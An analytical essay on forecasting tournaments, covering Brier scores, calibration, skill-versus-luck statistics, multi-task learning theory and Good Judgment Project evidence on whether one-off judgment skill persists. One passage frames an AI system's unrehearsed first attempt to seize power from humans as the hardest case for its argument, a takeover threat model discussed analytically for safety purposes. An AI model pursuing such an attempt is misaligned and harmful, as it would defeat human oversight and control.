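# Forecasting Tournaments and One-Shot Judgment: Whether Skill at Unique Events Can Be Selected and Carried to New Acts

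## Forecasting tournaments, unique events and the inference in question

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which participants give probabilities for many future events and receive scores once the outcomes are known. Most of the events concern politics, economics or public health, such as whether a government falls by a certain date, whether the oil price passes a threshold, or who becomes president of Russia. The best-known series ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set the questions. Five university-based teams competed, and the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Other tournaments run on public websites such as Metaculus, and AI systems now enter them. Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that ten professional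 forecasters beat the ten best bots in that summer's Metaculus round, but by a margin too small to distinguish from chance.

Nearly all of these events happen at most once, so nobody can practise on the event itself. Yet some forecasters do better than others year after year, which suggests that judging one-off events is a skill, and that testing forecasters on many different events can reveal it. If so, the same method might also find or train a person or machine able to carry out a decisive act at the first attempt.

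### From a question to a score

It is hard to hold forecasters to ordinary predictions. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. A forecaster who is wrong can also always claim that the event almost happened or is still coming. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US joint chiefs of staff put the odds of success at roughly 30% but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy allegedly took this to mean the odds were better than 30%, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019).

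A tournament question leaves less room for dispute. It names an event, a deadline and a resolution rule, which sets the conditions for recording a yes or a no. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from the first year of IARPA's tournament: would Silvio Berlusconi resign, lose a vote or otherwise leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012? The word "otherwise" prevents arguments over how he left. Another question asked whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%.

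Forecasters answer each question with a probability from 0% to 100% and can change it until the question closes. In the first two years of IARPA's tournament, questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, with a range of 2 to 418 days.

The usual score is the one Brier proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. It is the average squared difference, over all questions, between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gave Berlusconi's departure a 70% chance, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if Berlusconi goes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if he stays. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a certain but wrong one scores 1, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens.

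Brier, and later IARPA, added the squared errors for both answers, yes and no. This doubles every score, so the 70% forecast scores 0.18 or 0.98, and the worst possible score is 2. The two versions are easy to confuse. The 2019 chapter by Mellers and colleagues gives the two-answer formula but, for a 60% forecast that Bashar al-Assad would stay in power, reports scores of 0.16 and 0.36 instead of 0.32 and 0.72.

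A forecaster's score on a question is the average of their daily scores, so being right early improves it. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days, a forecaster says 40% for the first 50, 70% for the next 30 and 90% for the last 20, and the event happens just before the deadline. The daily scores are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01 in those three periods, which average 0.209 over the 100 days. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, explain that IARPA averaged first over the days of each question and then over questions, so a question open for a week counted as much as one open for several months.

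### Proper scoring rules

Brier worried that, under earlier ways of grading weather forecasts, forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive, because forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the point with a sensible-looking rule that fails the test. Under this rule, a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the correct answer, and higher scores are better. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest forecast of about 17% scores 0.72 on average, while an exaggerated forecast of 5% scores 0.80.

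For the Brier score a line of algebra settles the matter. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The stated forecast cannot change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster who believes 70% and states 70% expects a score of 0.21. Stating 90% raises the expected score to 0.25, and stating 100% raises it to 0.30. Other scoring rules are also proper, and they differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident errors. Of the common rules, the logarithmic rule, which underlies Metaculus' scores, is the harshest and the spherical rule is the mildest, with the Brier rule in between. When Mellers and colleagues rescored their 2014 results under all three, the main findings held.

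Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their own expected score by reporting what they believe, but contestants often care about their rank. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) gives the example of a forecaster who enters bad forecasts from puppet accounts to make her own look better. The timing of scoring can also reward misreporting. A question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve early only if the answer is yes. If scoring stops on that day, early forecasts carry more weight when the answer is yes than when it is no, so a forecaster gains by starting too high. Metaculus deals with this by averaging over the whole scheduled period and entering zeros for the days after an early resolution. IARPA averaged scores only over the days a question was open, so strictly speaking its method had the same flaw.

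### Calibration and discrimination

A good Brier score reflects two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

Suppose three forecasters estimate the chances of the same ten events, five of which end up happening. Ana gives every event a 50% chance. Ben gives five events an 80% chance and the other five a 20% chance. Four of the events he put at 80% happen, as does one of those he put at 20%. Carla divides the events exactly as Ben does but gives them chances of 100% and 0%.

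| Forecaster | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | perfect | none | 0.25 |
| Ben | perfect | good | 0.16 |
| Carla | overconfident | as good as Ben's | 0.20 |

Ana's forecasts are well calibrated but useless. Carla knows as much as Ben but loses part of the benefit by overstating what she knows. The figures follow from a decomposition that Merkle and Hartman trace to Murphy (1973), in which the Brier score equals the uncertainty in the questions, plus miscalibration, minus discrimination. The uncertainty here is 0.25. Discrimination lowers Ben's and Carla's scores by 0.09 each, and miscalibration raises Carla's by 0.04.

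Brier's own example was similar. It rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who had quoted the base rate, which is how often events of the kind have happened, would have said 30% every time and scored 0.42 on Brier's two-answer scale. The actual forecasts scored 0.19.

### What makes an event unique

A weather office can check its 30% forecasts against how often it rained on those days, but a unique event has only one outcome, so nobody can check its probability by repetition. *The Probabilities of Unique Events* (Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird, 2012) uses the example of Barack Obama's re-election that year, which betting sites put at around 54% at the time of writing. That number is meaningless to a frequentist, who understands a probability as the limit of a frequency over repeated observations, but meaningful to a Bayesian, who understands it as a degree of belief, since people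 plainly have beliefs about such events. Tournaments need only the Bayesian interpretation, because they collect stated beliefs and compare them with what happened.

The line between unique and repeatable events is less firm than the examples suggest. Some writers hold that every event is unique in some way, and that everything depends on the reference class, the set of past cases chosen as comparable. Obama was a sitting president seeking re-election, and most of those win, but he was also seeking it in a bad economy, and few presidents win then. Khemlani and colleagues note that if the rates for these two classes are 75% and 33%, those numbers alone do not determine the chance for a president in both, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. The forecaster needs further knowledge, and past frequencies cannot supply all of it.

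The outcome also won't show whether the forecaster got it right. A forecast of 70% gives the event a three in ten chance of not happening, so it is consistent with either outcome. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. It can shift the odds between two forecasters, but not by much. If one says 70% and the other 40%, the odds shift by 7 to 4 in favour of the first if the event happens, and by 2 to 1 in favour of the second if it doesn't. The score on a single question can even favour the worse forecaster, because someone who rashly says 99% beats everyone more cautious whenever the event happens.

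Even ten outcomes are a weak test of calibration. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, consider ten independent events, each forecast at 70%. The expected share that occur is 0.7 with a standard error of 0.14, so anything from about 0.5 to 0.9 is compatible with perfect calibration. Someone who forecasts only US presidential elections should expect a one-in-twenty surprise about once in 80 years.

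Checking such a forecast against the forecaster's other beliefs can sometimes reveal a fault before the outcome is known. The 39 people in an experiment by Khemlani and colleagues gave, on average, a 27% chance to a substantial fall in terrorist activity within ten years, and 26% to such a fall together with a terrorist nuclear attack. These averages imply only a 1% chance of a substantial fall without a nuclear attack. But a forecaster whose beliefs are perfectly coherent can still be wrong about nearly everything.

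Because a particular election cannot be repeated, tournament organisers score each forecaster across hundreds of different questions, on subjects such as coups, currencies and epidemics. This makes the base rate harder to interpret. The base rate of rainy days is meaningful, but the share of yes answers in a mixed list of questions depends partly on whether the organisers happened to ask if a leader would leave office or stay. Merkle and Hartman show that such arbitrary labelling changes the measured calibration and discrimination but not the Brier score.

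### The inference in five steps

The argument from tournaments to decisive acts has five steps. Steps 1 and 2 are observations, and steps 3 to 5 are conclusions, each broader than the one before. A reader can accept any of these conclusions and reject the next.

1. The questions do not repeat. The evidence here is the question lists themselves, and what matters is how much the questions have in common. Regime change and the spread of a disease are different problems. The oil price in two successive months is, strictly, two events, but for a forecaster it is close to being one problem set twice.

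2. Some forecasters still score better on later, different questions. The records that bear on this follow the same people from one season to the next, those of the Good Judgment Project above all. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, set out the rival view: the world is radically unpredictable, and an accurate forecaster is someone whose preconceptions happened to match it. On that view individual accuracy should show little or no consistency across questions. Statistical theory is needed as well, to tell how much consistency luck alone would produce.

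3. So a general skill at one-off judgment exists, and a contest can select for it. "General" is the word that needs support, from comparisons across topics and time horizons and from events with no close precedent. Controlled experiments, which assign training at random, help to separate skill from such things as hours spent on the news. Kokotajlo thinks that the practices of good forecasters look like general ways of finding the truth, while warning that the questions mostly concerned geopolitics no more than a few years ahead.

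4. So competence at one-shot acts can be selected through many different one-shot trials. A one-shot act is an action that must succeed at the first attempt, because nobody can undo or retry a failure. The joint chiefs' 30% was a judgment; the landing at the Bay of Pigs was an act. The relevant evidence comes from studies of transfer, meaning better performance on a kind of task that was not practised as a result of practice or selection on others, and from the records of people and organisations doing difficult things for the first time.

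5. So AI training could produce such competence, even for an act never rehearsed. Training exposes a system to problems from some task distribution, the range of problems and their frequencies, and strengthens whatever scores well. One kind of evidence is the accuracy of AI forecasters on events that came after their training. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares them with superforecasters, people who finished in the top 2% of a Good Judgment Project season or whom organisers later recruited to the same standard. Another kind is how trained systems perform on tasks outside their training distribution. The hardest case is a first attempt by an AI system to take power from humans, where the evidence is indirect and much depends on what in training, if anything, would resemble the attempt.

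## What scores on many different events can measure in theory

### Whether a single event has a probability

The mathematician Richard von Mises held that a single event has no probability. In a 1940 address, *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, he limited the theory to repetitive events such as games of chance or deaths in a large population. He based it on the kollektiv, an endless sequence of observations in which the frequency of each result approaches a limit. That limit is the result's probability, and it is a property of the whole sequence. An insurer can estimate what share of healthy 40-year-old men will die before they turn 41, but for von Mises the figure is not a fact about any one of them. He refused to apply the theory to whether Napoleon was a historical person or a solar myth, because that question does not belong to a sequence of uniform observations. By his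 reasoning, the 70% in a forecast that Berlusconi will leave office is not a probability either.

Most events belong to several sequences, which can give different probabilities. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes a 1949 passage in which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class. Obama's re-election is a typical case, with a probability of 75% among sitting presidents and 33% in a bad economy.

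The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti made probability a property of the person judging. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) presents de Finetti's definition in terms of bets. A person's probability for an event is the price at which they would consider it fair to either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. De Finetti requires only coherence, meaning that no combination of bets the person considers fair may guarantee a loss. Someone who would pay 0.70 for a ticket on yes and 0.40 for a ticket on no is incoherent, because the two tickets cost 1.10 together and always pay exactly 1. The ordinary rules of probability follow from this requirement.

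De Finetti's definition makes sense of a forecast about Berlusconi, but coherence is a weak requirement. The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, describes a coherent person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one. The reference class problem also remains. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that subjectivists have their own version of it, because the probability of a proposition can change with how one classifies it. *A Unifying Perspective* denies that there is a problem, because it holds that a prediction always depends on a particular description of the event. Either way, a forecaster has to choose a description, and some people may choose better than others.

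### What repeats when the event does not

Dawid argues that calibration offers a way to grade subjective forecasts without settling what a true probability is. Checking calibration involves counting frequencies, as in von Mises's theory, but does not require repeated trials under constant conditions. Dawid prefers to treat a forecast of 30% as an estimate of the outcome, which is either 1 or 0, rather than of some hidden chance.

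Dawid discusses an extreme case of pooling unrelated events, in which someone estimates a long list of quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and the population of the USSR. For each, the person gives a median, a figure they consider the true value equally likely to be above or below. Suppose that 80% of the true values turn out to be higher. If the person had regarded the questions as independent, this result would be as surprising as a fair coin landing heads 80% of the time over thousands of tosses. Following a 1977 paper by Harrison, Dawid concludes that the estimates were never independent, because the same person made them all. A habit of guessing low, for example, affects every estimate on the list.

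Each event in a tournament happens only once, but a forecaster applies the same method to many events. The method includes how the forecaster picks a reference class, how much weight they give to a news report, and how readily they move away from 50%. An average score measures how well that method works on the kind of question the organisers ask.

Dawid then proved that coherent forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run. They must expect this even on a subset of occasions that a critic picks, such as all the days that follow a rainy day, as long as the critic picks each occasion before its outcome is known. Dawid found this disturbing because real forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet a coherent one has to dismiss the possibility however strong the evidence. He concluded that sensible forecasters should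 treat their beliefs as a provisional system and repair it when it fails, even if that makes them incoherent. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) report in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that without feedback on outcomes, a coherent forecaster expects calibration only under a further condition. Tournament forecasters often lack this feedback because they answer many questions before the first ones close.

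*The calibration question* (1984) objects that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to the probability of any particular event, and that calibration characterises a person's whole body of opinion. This is hardly an objection to a tournament, which aims to grade the person, but it counts for more when somebody wants to rely on one forecast about one decisive event. Recent work in machine learning makes a similar distinction. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that although nobody can measure an individual probability, anyone can measure the average outcome in a large enough reference class and reject a model that gets it wrong. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, argue that making many predictions at once eases the reference class problem but does not solve the problem of the single case.

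### Why quoting the base rate is calibrated and useless

The decomposition that separated Ana, Ben and Carla comes from Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). To compute it, one sorts a forecaster's N forecasts into groups by the probability stated. Group k contains n_k forecasts of probability q_k, and a fraction f_k of its events happened. The fraction of all N events that happened, the base rate, is f. Then

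Brier score = f(1 − f) − Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − f)² + Σ (n_k/N)(q_k − f_k)².

From left to right, the terms are uncertainty, discrimination and calibration error. Ben's discrimination is 0.3², or 0.09, because the frequency in each of his two groups is 0.3 from the base rate. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the terms intuitively by replacing each stated probability with the frequency in its group. Calibration error is how much this correction improves the score, and discrimination is how much the corrected forecasts beat those of someone who always quotes the base rate.

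If a forecaster always quotes the base rate, as Ana does, all the forecasts fall into one group, in which q_k, f_k and f are equal, so both sums are zero. If a fifth of the questions on a list resolve as yes, saying 20% every time scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated but contain no information about which questions will resolve as yes. Foster and Hart (2023) illustrate this with a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0 and the second 0.25.

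The uncertainty term also makes raw scores hard to compare across tournaments. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, concludes that no fair comparison exists between sets of events with different frequencies. Forecasting the base rate for every event scores 0.25 if half the events happen and 0.09 if one in ten does. A score of 0.10 would therefore be impressive in the first tournament but worse than the base rate in the second.

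Small samples also distort the decomposition. According to *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, the standard formula overestimates calibration error. For example, if a forecaster states each probability only once, every group holds a single event, and its frequency is either 0 or 1. The formula then assigns the highest possible discrimination and counts the entire Brier score as calibration error, however good the forecasts were. Analysts reduce this distortion by rounding forecasts into a few broad groups, which loses some detail.

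### Calibration with no knowledge of the process

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run without knowing the base rate or anything else about what produces the events. They describe forecasting as a game in which Nature chooses the sequence of outcomes. The forecaster has to randomise, because any method that doesn't will do badly on some sequence. Oakes (1985), replying to Dawid, had already constructed such a case for any given forecasting rule. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) gives a simple example, in which an opponent sees each forecast and makes the event happen if and only if the forecast is below 50%, so every forecast misses by at least 50 percentage points.

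Randomising can protect a forecaster's record even against an opponent who chooses the outcomes. In one such method, the forecaster tracks how often events have happened after each probability used so far. Suppose that events have happened too often after forecasts of 40% and too seldom after forecasts of 41%. The forecaster picks between 40% and 41% at random, with odds that depend on the size of the two past errors. The opponent has to choose the outcome before seeing the pick, so neither choice reliably makes the record worse, and over a long sequence the errors shrink. The method uses only past forecasts and outcomes, so it would work equally well on coups, rain or coin tosses.

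Decision-makers still have reason to want calibrated forecasts. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that someone who acts on them at face value could not have done better in the long run by treating every 70% as some other number. But calibration is weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything. For Foster and Hart, expertise lies in how a forecaster sorts events into groups, which discrimination measures. They also show that the calibration of an expert who sorts well can be fixed by replacing each forecast of 80%, for example, with how often events have happened after the expert's earlier forecasts of 80%. Someone who knows nothing about politics could make this correction but could not do the sorting.

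All these guarantees apply to long sequences with feedback after every event. A human forecaster who is well calibrated over a few hundred political questions probably did not use such a trick. Still, claims of skill at one-off events should rest on discrimination, or on a Brier score clearly better than the score from always forecasting the base rate.

### How many questions separate skill from luck

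Suppose every event on a list has a true probability of 0.7. De Finetti would have rejected the phrase, but the arithmetic needs it. One forecaster always says 0.7 and another always says 0.6. When an event happens, their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecaster gains 0.07 on the other. When it does not happen, the errors are 0.49 and 0.36, and the better forecaster loses 0.13. The expected gain per question is

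0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01.

The two possible results lie 0.20 apart, so the standard deviation of the gain is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092, which is nine times the expected gain. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average gain is 0.092/√n. The expected gain equals two standard errors when √n is about 18.3, or about 336 questions. Over 100 questions, the worse forecaster has a 12% chance of finishing ahead.

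Luck matters so much because an error of d in a forecast worsens the average score by only d², while the swings from question to question are proportional to d. If one forecaster is exactly right and the other is always off by d in the same direction, telling them apart takes 16p(1 − p)/d² questions, where p is the true probability. When p is 0.3 or 0.7, it takes 84 questions to detect an error of 20 percentage points and 1,344 to detect an error of 5 points. With a true probability of 0.5 and an error of 10 points, the formula gives 400, the figure that MacKay reaches. MacKay, a mathematician at York, had won his department's forecasting contest on the 2010 football World Cup. His margin over 64 matches was 0.002 per match, far below the 0.02 that he suggests as a rule of thumb, and the runner-up had copied the bookmakers' odds. He concludes that he probably got lucky.

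The 336 questions also have to be independent. Questions about the same war or currency crisis are not, because the same unexpected events affect their outcomes. If the gains on any two questions have a correlation of just 0.01, the 336 questions carry no more information than about 77 independent ones. A tournament with a few hundred questions can therefore detect large differences in skill between two people but will often miss small ones.

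In a large field, the most accurate forecaster is less likely to win, because more contestants can get lucky. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated contests of 100 questions. In the model, a forecaster with a typical error of 10 percentage points beat one with a typical error of 15 points 78% of the time. But when 300 contestants competed at once, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won. The most accurate contestants gave almost the same forecasts and so received almost the same score. The others' forecasts varied more, and among so many contestants a few happened to err in the right direction repeatedly. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem with a single question. If the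 true probability is 50% and the contestants say 50%, 90% and 10%, the one who says 50% cannot win, because one of the other two will score better whatever happens.

Aldous's result depends on his assumptions. When he gave even the best contestants a typical error of 10 or 15 points, better forecasters won more often than worse ones, although the winners were still not concentrated among the very best forecasters. He also assumed that contestants err independently, which he calls unrealistic because people who work from the same evidence tend to err in the same direction. For real tournaments, his warning applies mainly to first place in one short contest.

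Frongillo and colleagues work out how many questions are enough in general. With n fixed forecasters who report honestly, the top scorer is within ε of the best available accuracy, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of independent questions reaches

2 ln(n/δ)/ε².

No method of picking a winner can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The number of questions required depends much more on the precision sought than on the number of contestants. Going from 300 contestants to 3,000 raises it by about a quarter at 95% confidence. Coming within 0.01 of the best among 300 people requires about 174,000 questions. That number guarantees the result even in the worst case, and forecasters who mostly agree need far fewer, as the figure of 336 for two of them indicates. No human tournament comes close to 174,000 questions, so organisers who look for the single best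 forecaster have no such guarantee, though finding a group that is better than average is much easier.

### How far a selected group should fall back

Selecting the top scorers selects for luck as well as skill, so the group should do less well the next time. Suppose that scores follow a normal curve and an organiser keeps the top 2%, the cut-off for superforecasters in the Good Judgment Project. This group averages about 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean. On a second, comparable set of questions, it should average r × 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean, where r is the reliability of the scores. Reliability is the share of the variation between forecasters that comes from lasting differences, and it equals the correlation between scores on the two sets.

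If scores are pure luck, r is 0 and the group falls all the way back to the average. If r is 0.5, the group stays 1.2 standard deviations above average, which is still better than 88% of the original field. If scores reflect both skill and luck, the group should therefore decline somewhat, and only a fall all the way to the average would suggest that there had been no skill.

Longer tournaments produce more reliable scores. If lasting differences between forecasters have a standard deviation of s, and luck adds a standard deviation of l on each independent question, then over n questions

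r = s²/(s² + l²/n).

For example, if s = 0.02 and l = 0.1, reliability is 0.5 after 25 questions, 0.8 after 100 and 0.94 after 400. With these figures, 100 questions are enough to pick out a strong group but too few to say who in the group is best. Item response models, which allow for differences between questions, are meant to measure skill more precisely from the same record.

It matters that the two sets of questions are comparable. If the first set is about elections and the second about epidemics, the correlation between scores on them will be lower than r to the extent that skill at one fails to carry over to the other. If there is a general skill at one-off judgment, scores should correlate about as strongly across topics as within them. Something other than selection may also affect scores on the second set. The Good Judgment Project placed its top scorers together in elite teams,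 and if teamwork improved their forecasts, it would have masked part of the decline.

### Learning from many tasks

Selection works only if someone in the pool is already good. The more ambitious idea is that practice on many different problems can make a learner better at ones it has never seen. Baxter proved a version of this for machine learning in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000).

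Baxter's learner faces an environment, or task distribution, which is a set of possible tasks together with the probability of meeting each one. The learner receives n tasks drawn at random from the environment, with m examples of each, and has a choice of hypothesis spaces. A hypothesis space is a set of candidate rules, such as all the rules that rely on certain features of an image. The learner looks for a space that contains a good rule for each practice task, rather than for one rule that solves them all. In handwriting recognition, a space whose rules first correct small rotations of the image would help with every character. Baxter mentions an experiment in which he and Bartlett trained a measure of the distance between images on 400 Japanese characters, then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 other characters.

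The theorem bounds the gap between practice and new tasks. For large enough n and m, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every space the learner might choose. Its average error on new tasks from the environment exceeds its average error on the practice tasks by at most ε, where a space's error on a task means the error of the best rule it contains. The number of tasks that suffices is

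n = (256/ε²) ln(8C/δ),

where C, the capacity, measures how varied the available spaces are. The constants are very cautious. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula asks for about 130,000 tasks even if C has its smallest possible value of 1, whereas 400 characters were enough for Baxter and Bartlett. The theorem is more useful for how the requirement grows than for the number itself.

The proof assumes that the practice tasks are a random sample of the tasks to come, much as a pollster assumes that respondents are a random sample of voters. If the next task comes from a different distribution, the theorem gives no bound on the error. The learner may still do well, perhaps because the new task shares some structure with the old ones, but that would need to be shown separately.

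Even within the environment, the guarantee covers only average error. Baxter notes that it "does not rule out really bad performance on some tasks". It only limits how common such tasks can be. If the average error on new tasks is at most 0.05, then at most one task in ten can have an error of 0.5 or more. A rare kind of task has almost no effect on the average, so a learner can fail at that kind every time and still satisfy the bound. The guarantee is therefore reassuring for a forecaster who will answer hundreds of questions, but much less so for someone who will face one task that matters more than all the rest.

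The theorem applies to forecasting if we treat each topic, such as elections or epidemics, as a task and each question as an example. Practice on many topics then reduces the number of examples the learner needs on a new topic. The learner still needs some examples to find the good rule within the space, and an event without precedent supplies none. If we instead treat all questions as examples of one large task, the ordinary theory of learning applies. The learner can then answer a new question without further examples, but the guarantee covers only questions from the same source as the old ones. In IARPA's tournament that source was the organisers' list of mostly short-term geopolitical questions, and a decisive act that nobody has tried is not a random draw from such a list.

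### Selecting forecasters and improving them

A contest among forecasters whose methods stay fixed shows who was already good, and its winner can be no better than the best entrant. Feedback changes forecasters and can produce a method that none of them had at the start. Reinforcement learning on forecasts, for example, adjusts an AI model according to its scores.

Calibration is the easiest thing to improve. Dawid discusses the common advice that forecasters should say 20% instead of 30% if the events they give a 30% chance happen 20% of the time. Discrimination is harder to improve because forecasters have to learn which signs distinguish events that happen from those that do not, and each outcome gives them only a yes or a no.

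Luck makes learning harder, just as it makes selection harder. A forecaster who wonders whether to say 0.6 in cases where she used to say 0.7 is in effect comparing two forecasters, and she needs the same 336 outcomes to tell them apart. She also has many more than two methods to choose from, since every possible adjustment is another method. The logarithm of capacity in Baxter's formula plays the same role as the logarithm of the number of forecasters in that of Frongillo and colleagues. Searching among many methods therefore takes more data than choosing from a short list, unless the learner gets something more informative than outcomes, such as instruction or an explanation of what went wrong.

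People who score well in tournaments for several years may have been good from the beginning, learned from their results, or both. Aldous points out that if contests are poor at identifying ability, the success of the Good Judgment Project's elite forecasters strengthens the case that its training worked. To separate the effects of ability and training, researchers have to assign training at random and compare people who received it with people who did not.

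## Whether forecasting skill persists across questions that never repeat

Before the Good Judgment Project, the evidence on political forecasting was discouraging. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts from professionals between 1987 and 2003, some about events five years ahead. In 1988, for example, he asked whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Gorbachev. Mellers and colleagues write that the experts struggled to beat simple actuarial models or even chance. Kokotajlo adds that simply extending past trends beat every expert, and that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast five years ahead.

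The experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and doubt their own forecasts, outscored those he called hedgehogs, who apply one big theory to everything. But a difference between two types of people does not show that a person who did well on one set of questions will do well on the next. The Good Judgment Project followed the same people long enough to test this.

### The same forecasters over two years

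According to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016), more than 25,000 people made well over a million predictions in IARPA's tournament. The best evidence on persistence comes from a much smaller group, the 743 volunteers analysed by Mellers and colleagues, who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 predictions. IARPA asked 199 questions in those years, and the average participant attempted 121. About three-quarters of the questions had a yes or no answer. The others offered up to five answers or depended on a condition, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device if the United Nations extended its sanctions list. Participants received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy.

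Their average score was 0.30 on the two-answer Brier scale. Someone who spread the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53.

To see whether early success lasted, the researchers ranked everyone after 25 questions had closed, of which participants had attempted about 15 on average. They then followed the best 100 and the worst 100 over the remaining 174 questions. The two groups stayed apart for the rest of the two years, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations of the scores on a question. If the early differences had been due to luck alone, the groups would have converged. The gap was large, since forecasters' overall averages had a standard deviation of only 0.29 on this scale.

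The researchers also measured how consistent people's scores were across questions, using Cronbach's alpha, which estimates the reliability r from the previous section. Alpha was 0.88. Some of this consistency came from the experimental conditions. The project had randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without training, and most kept those conditions in the second year. Someone in a good team would therefore do better in both years without being more skilled. But team and training assignments together explained only about 12% of the variation in accuracy. Removing that share would lower the consistency from 0.88 to about 0.86.

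People who forecast more accurately on questions about one region, such as Latin America, also tended to do better on questions about other regions. The same held across answer formats and across short and long questions, and a single factor captured much of the variation. These results suggest that forecasting skill is fairly general, but they cover only world politics and economics, and positive correlations do not show that skill carries over fully from one topic to another.

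Kokotajlo cites Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting* for a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' performance in one year and the next. That is slightly lower than the two-year study would suggest, because an alpha of 0.88 implies a reliability of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for the 60 or so questions a person answered in a year. Kokotajlo suspects that changes in volunteers' lives, such as a new child or a new job, lowered the correlation.

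### Why the top 2% did not fall back

After each season, the project invited its best forecasters to join elite teams. To qualify in the first selection, forecasters had to answer at least 45 questions and score in the top 2% of their experimental condition, according to Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018) in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*. If one declined, the project invited the next in line.

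Regression to the mean should have made this group less accurate the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate, "defying expectations of regression toward the mean 2 years in a row". Yet only about 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next, according to Kokotajlo, who again cites the book. These findings are compatible because a group's average can hold steady while some members slip just below a strict cut-off and others improve.

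The 70% figure is surprisingly high. If scores follow a normal curve and correlate at 0.65 between years, the top 2% should average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean the next year, down from 2.4, and only about 27% should make the top 2% again. For 70% to do so through lasting skill alone, the correlation would have to be about 0.95.

The elite teams probably explain most of the difference. When the project selected superforecasters, it also gave them excellent teammates and made sure they all had training. Horowitz and colleagues estimated the effect using regression discontinuity, which compares people just above the cut-off with people just below it. Forecasters on either side had nearly the same skill, so the comparison resembles an experiment that invites people at random. An invitation improved accuracy in the next year by 0.265 standard deviations of the scores on a question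 (standard error 0.035). The estimate includes people who declined the invitation, so it probably understates the effect of joining.

Since forecasters' overall averages had a standard deviation of 0.29, the invitation improved scores by about 0.9 standard deviations. Added to the expected 1.6, this puts superforecasters at about 2.5, very close to where they started. It also raises the share expected to keep their status to roughly 60% or 65%. The calculation is rough because the figures come from different samples and the effect on people near the cut-off may not apply to the very best. But it suggests that superforecasters did regress towards the mean, and that the elite teams offset the decline.

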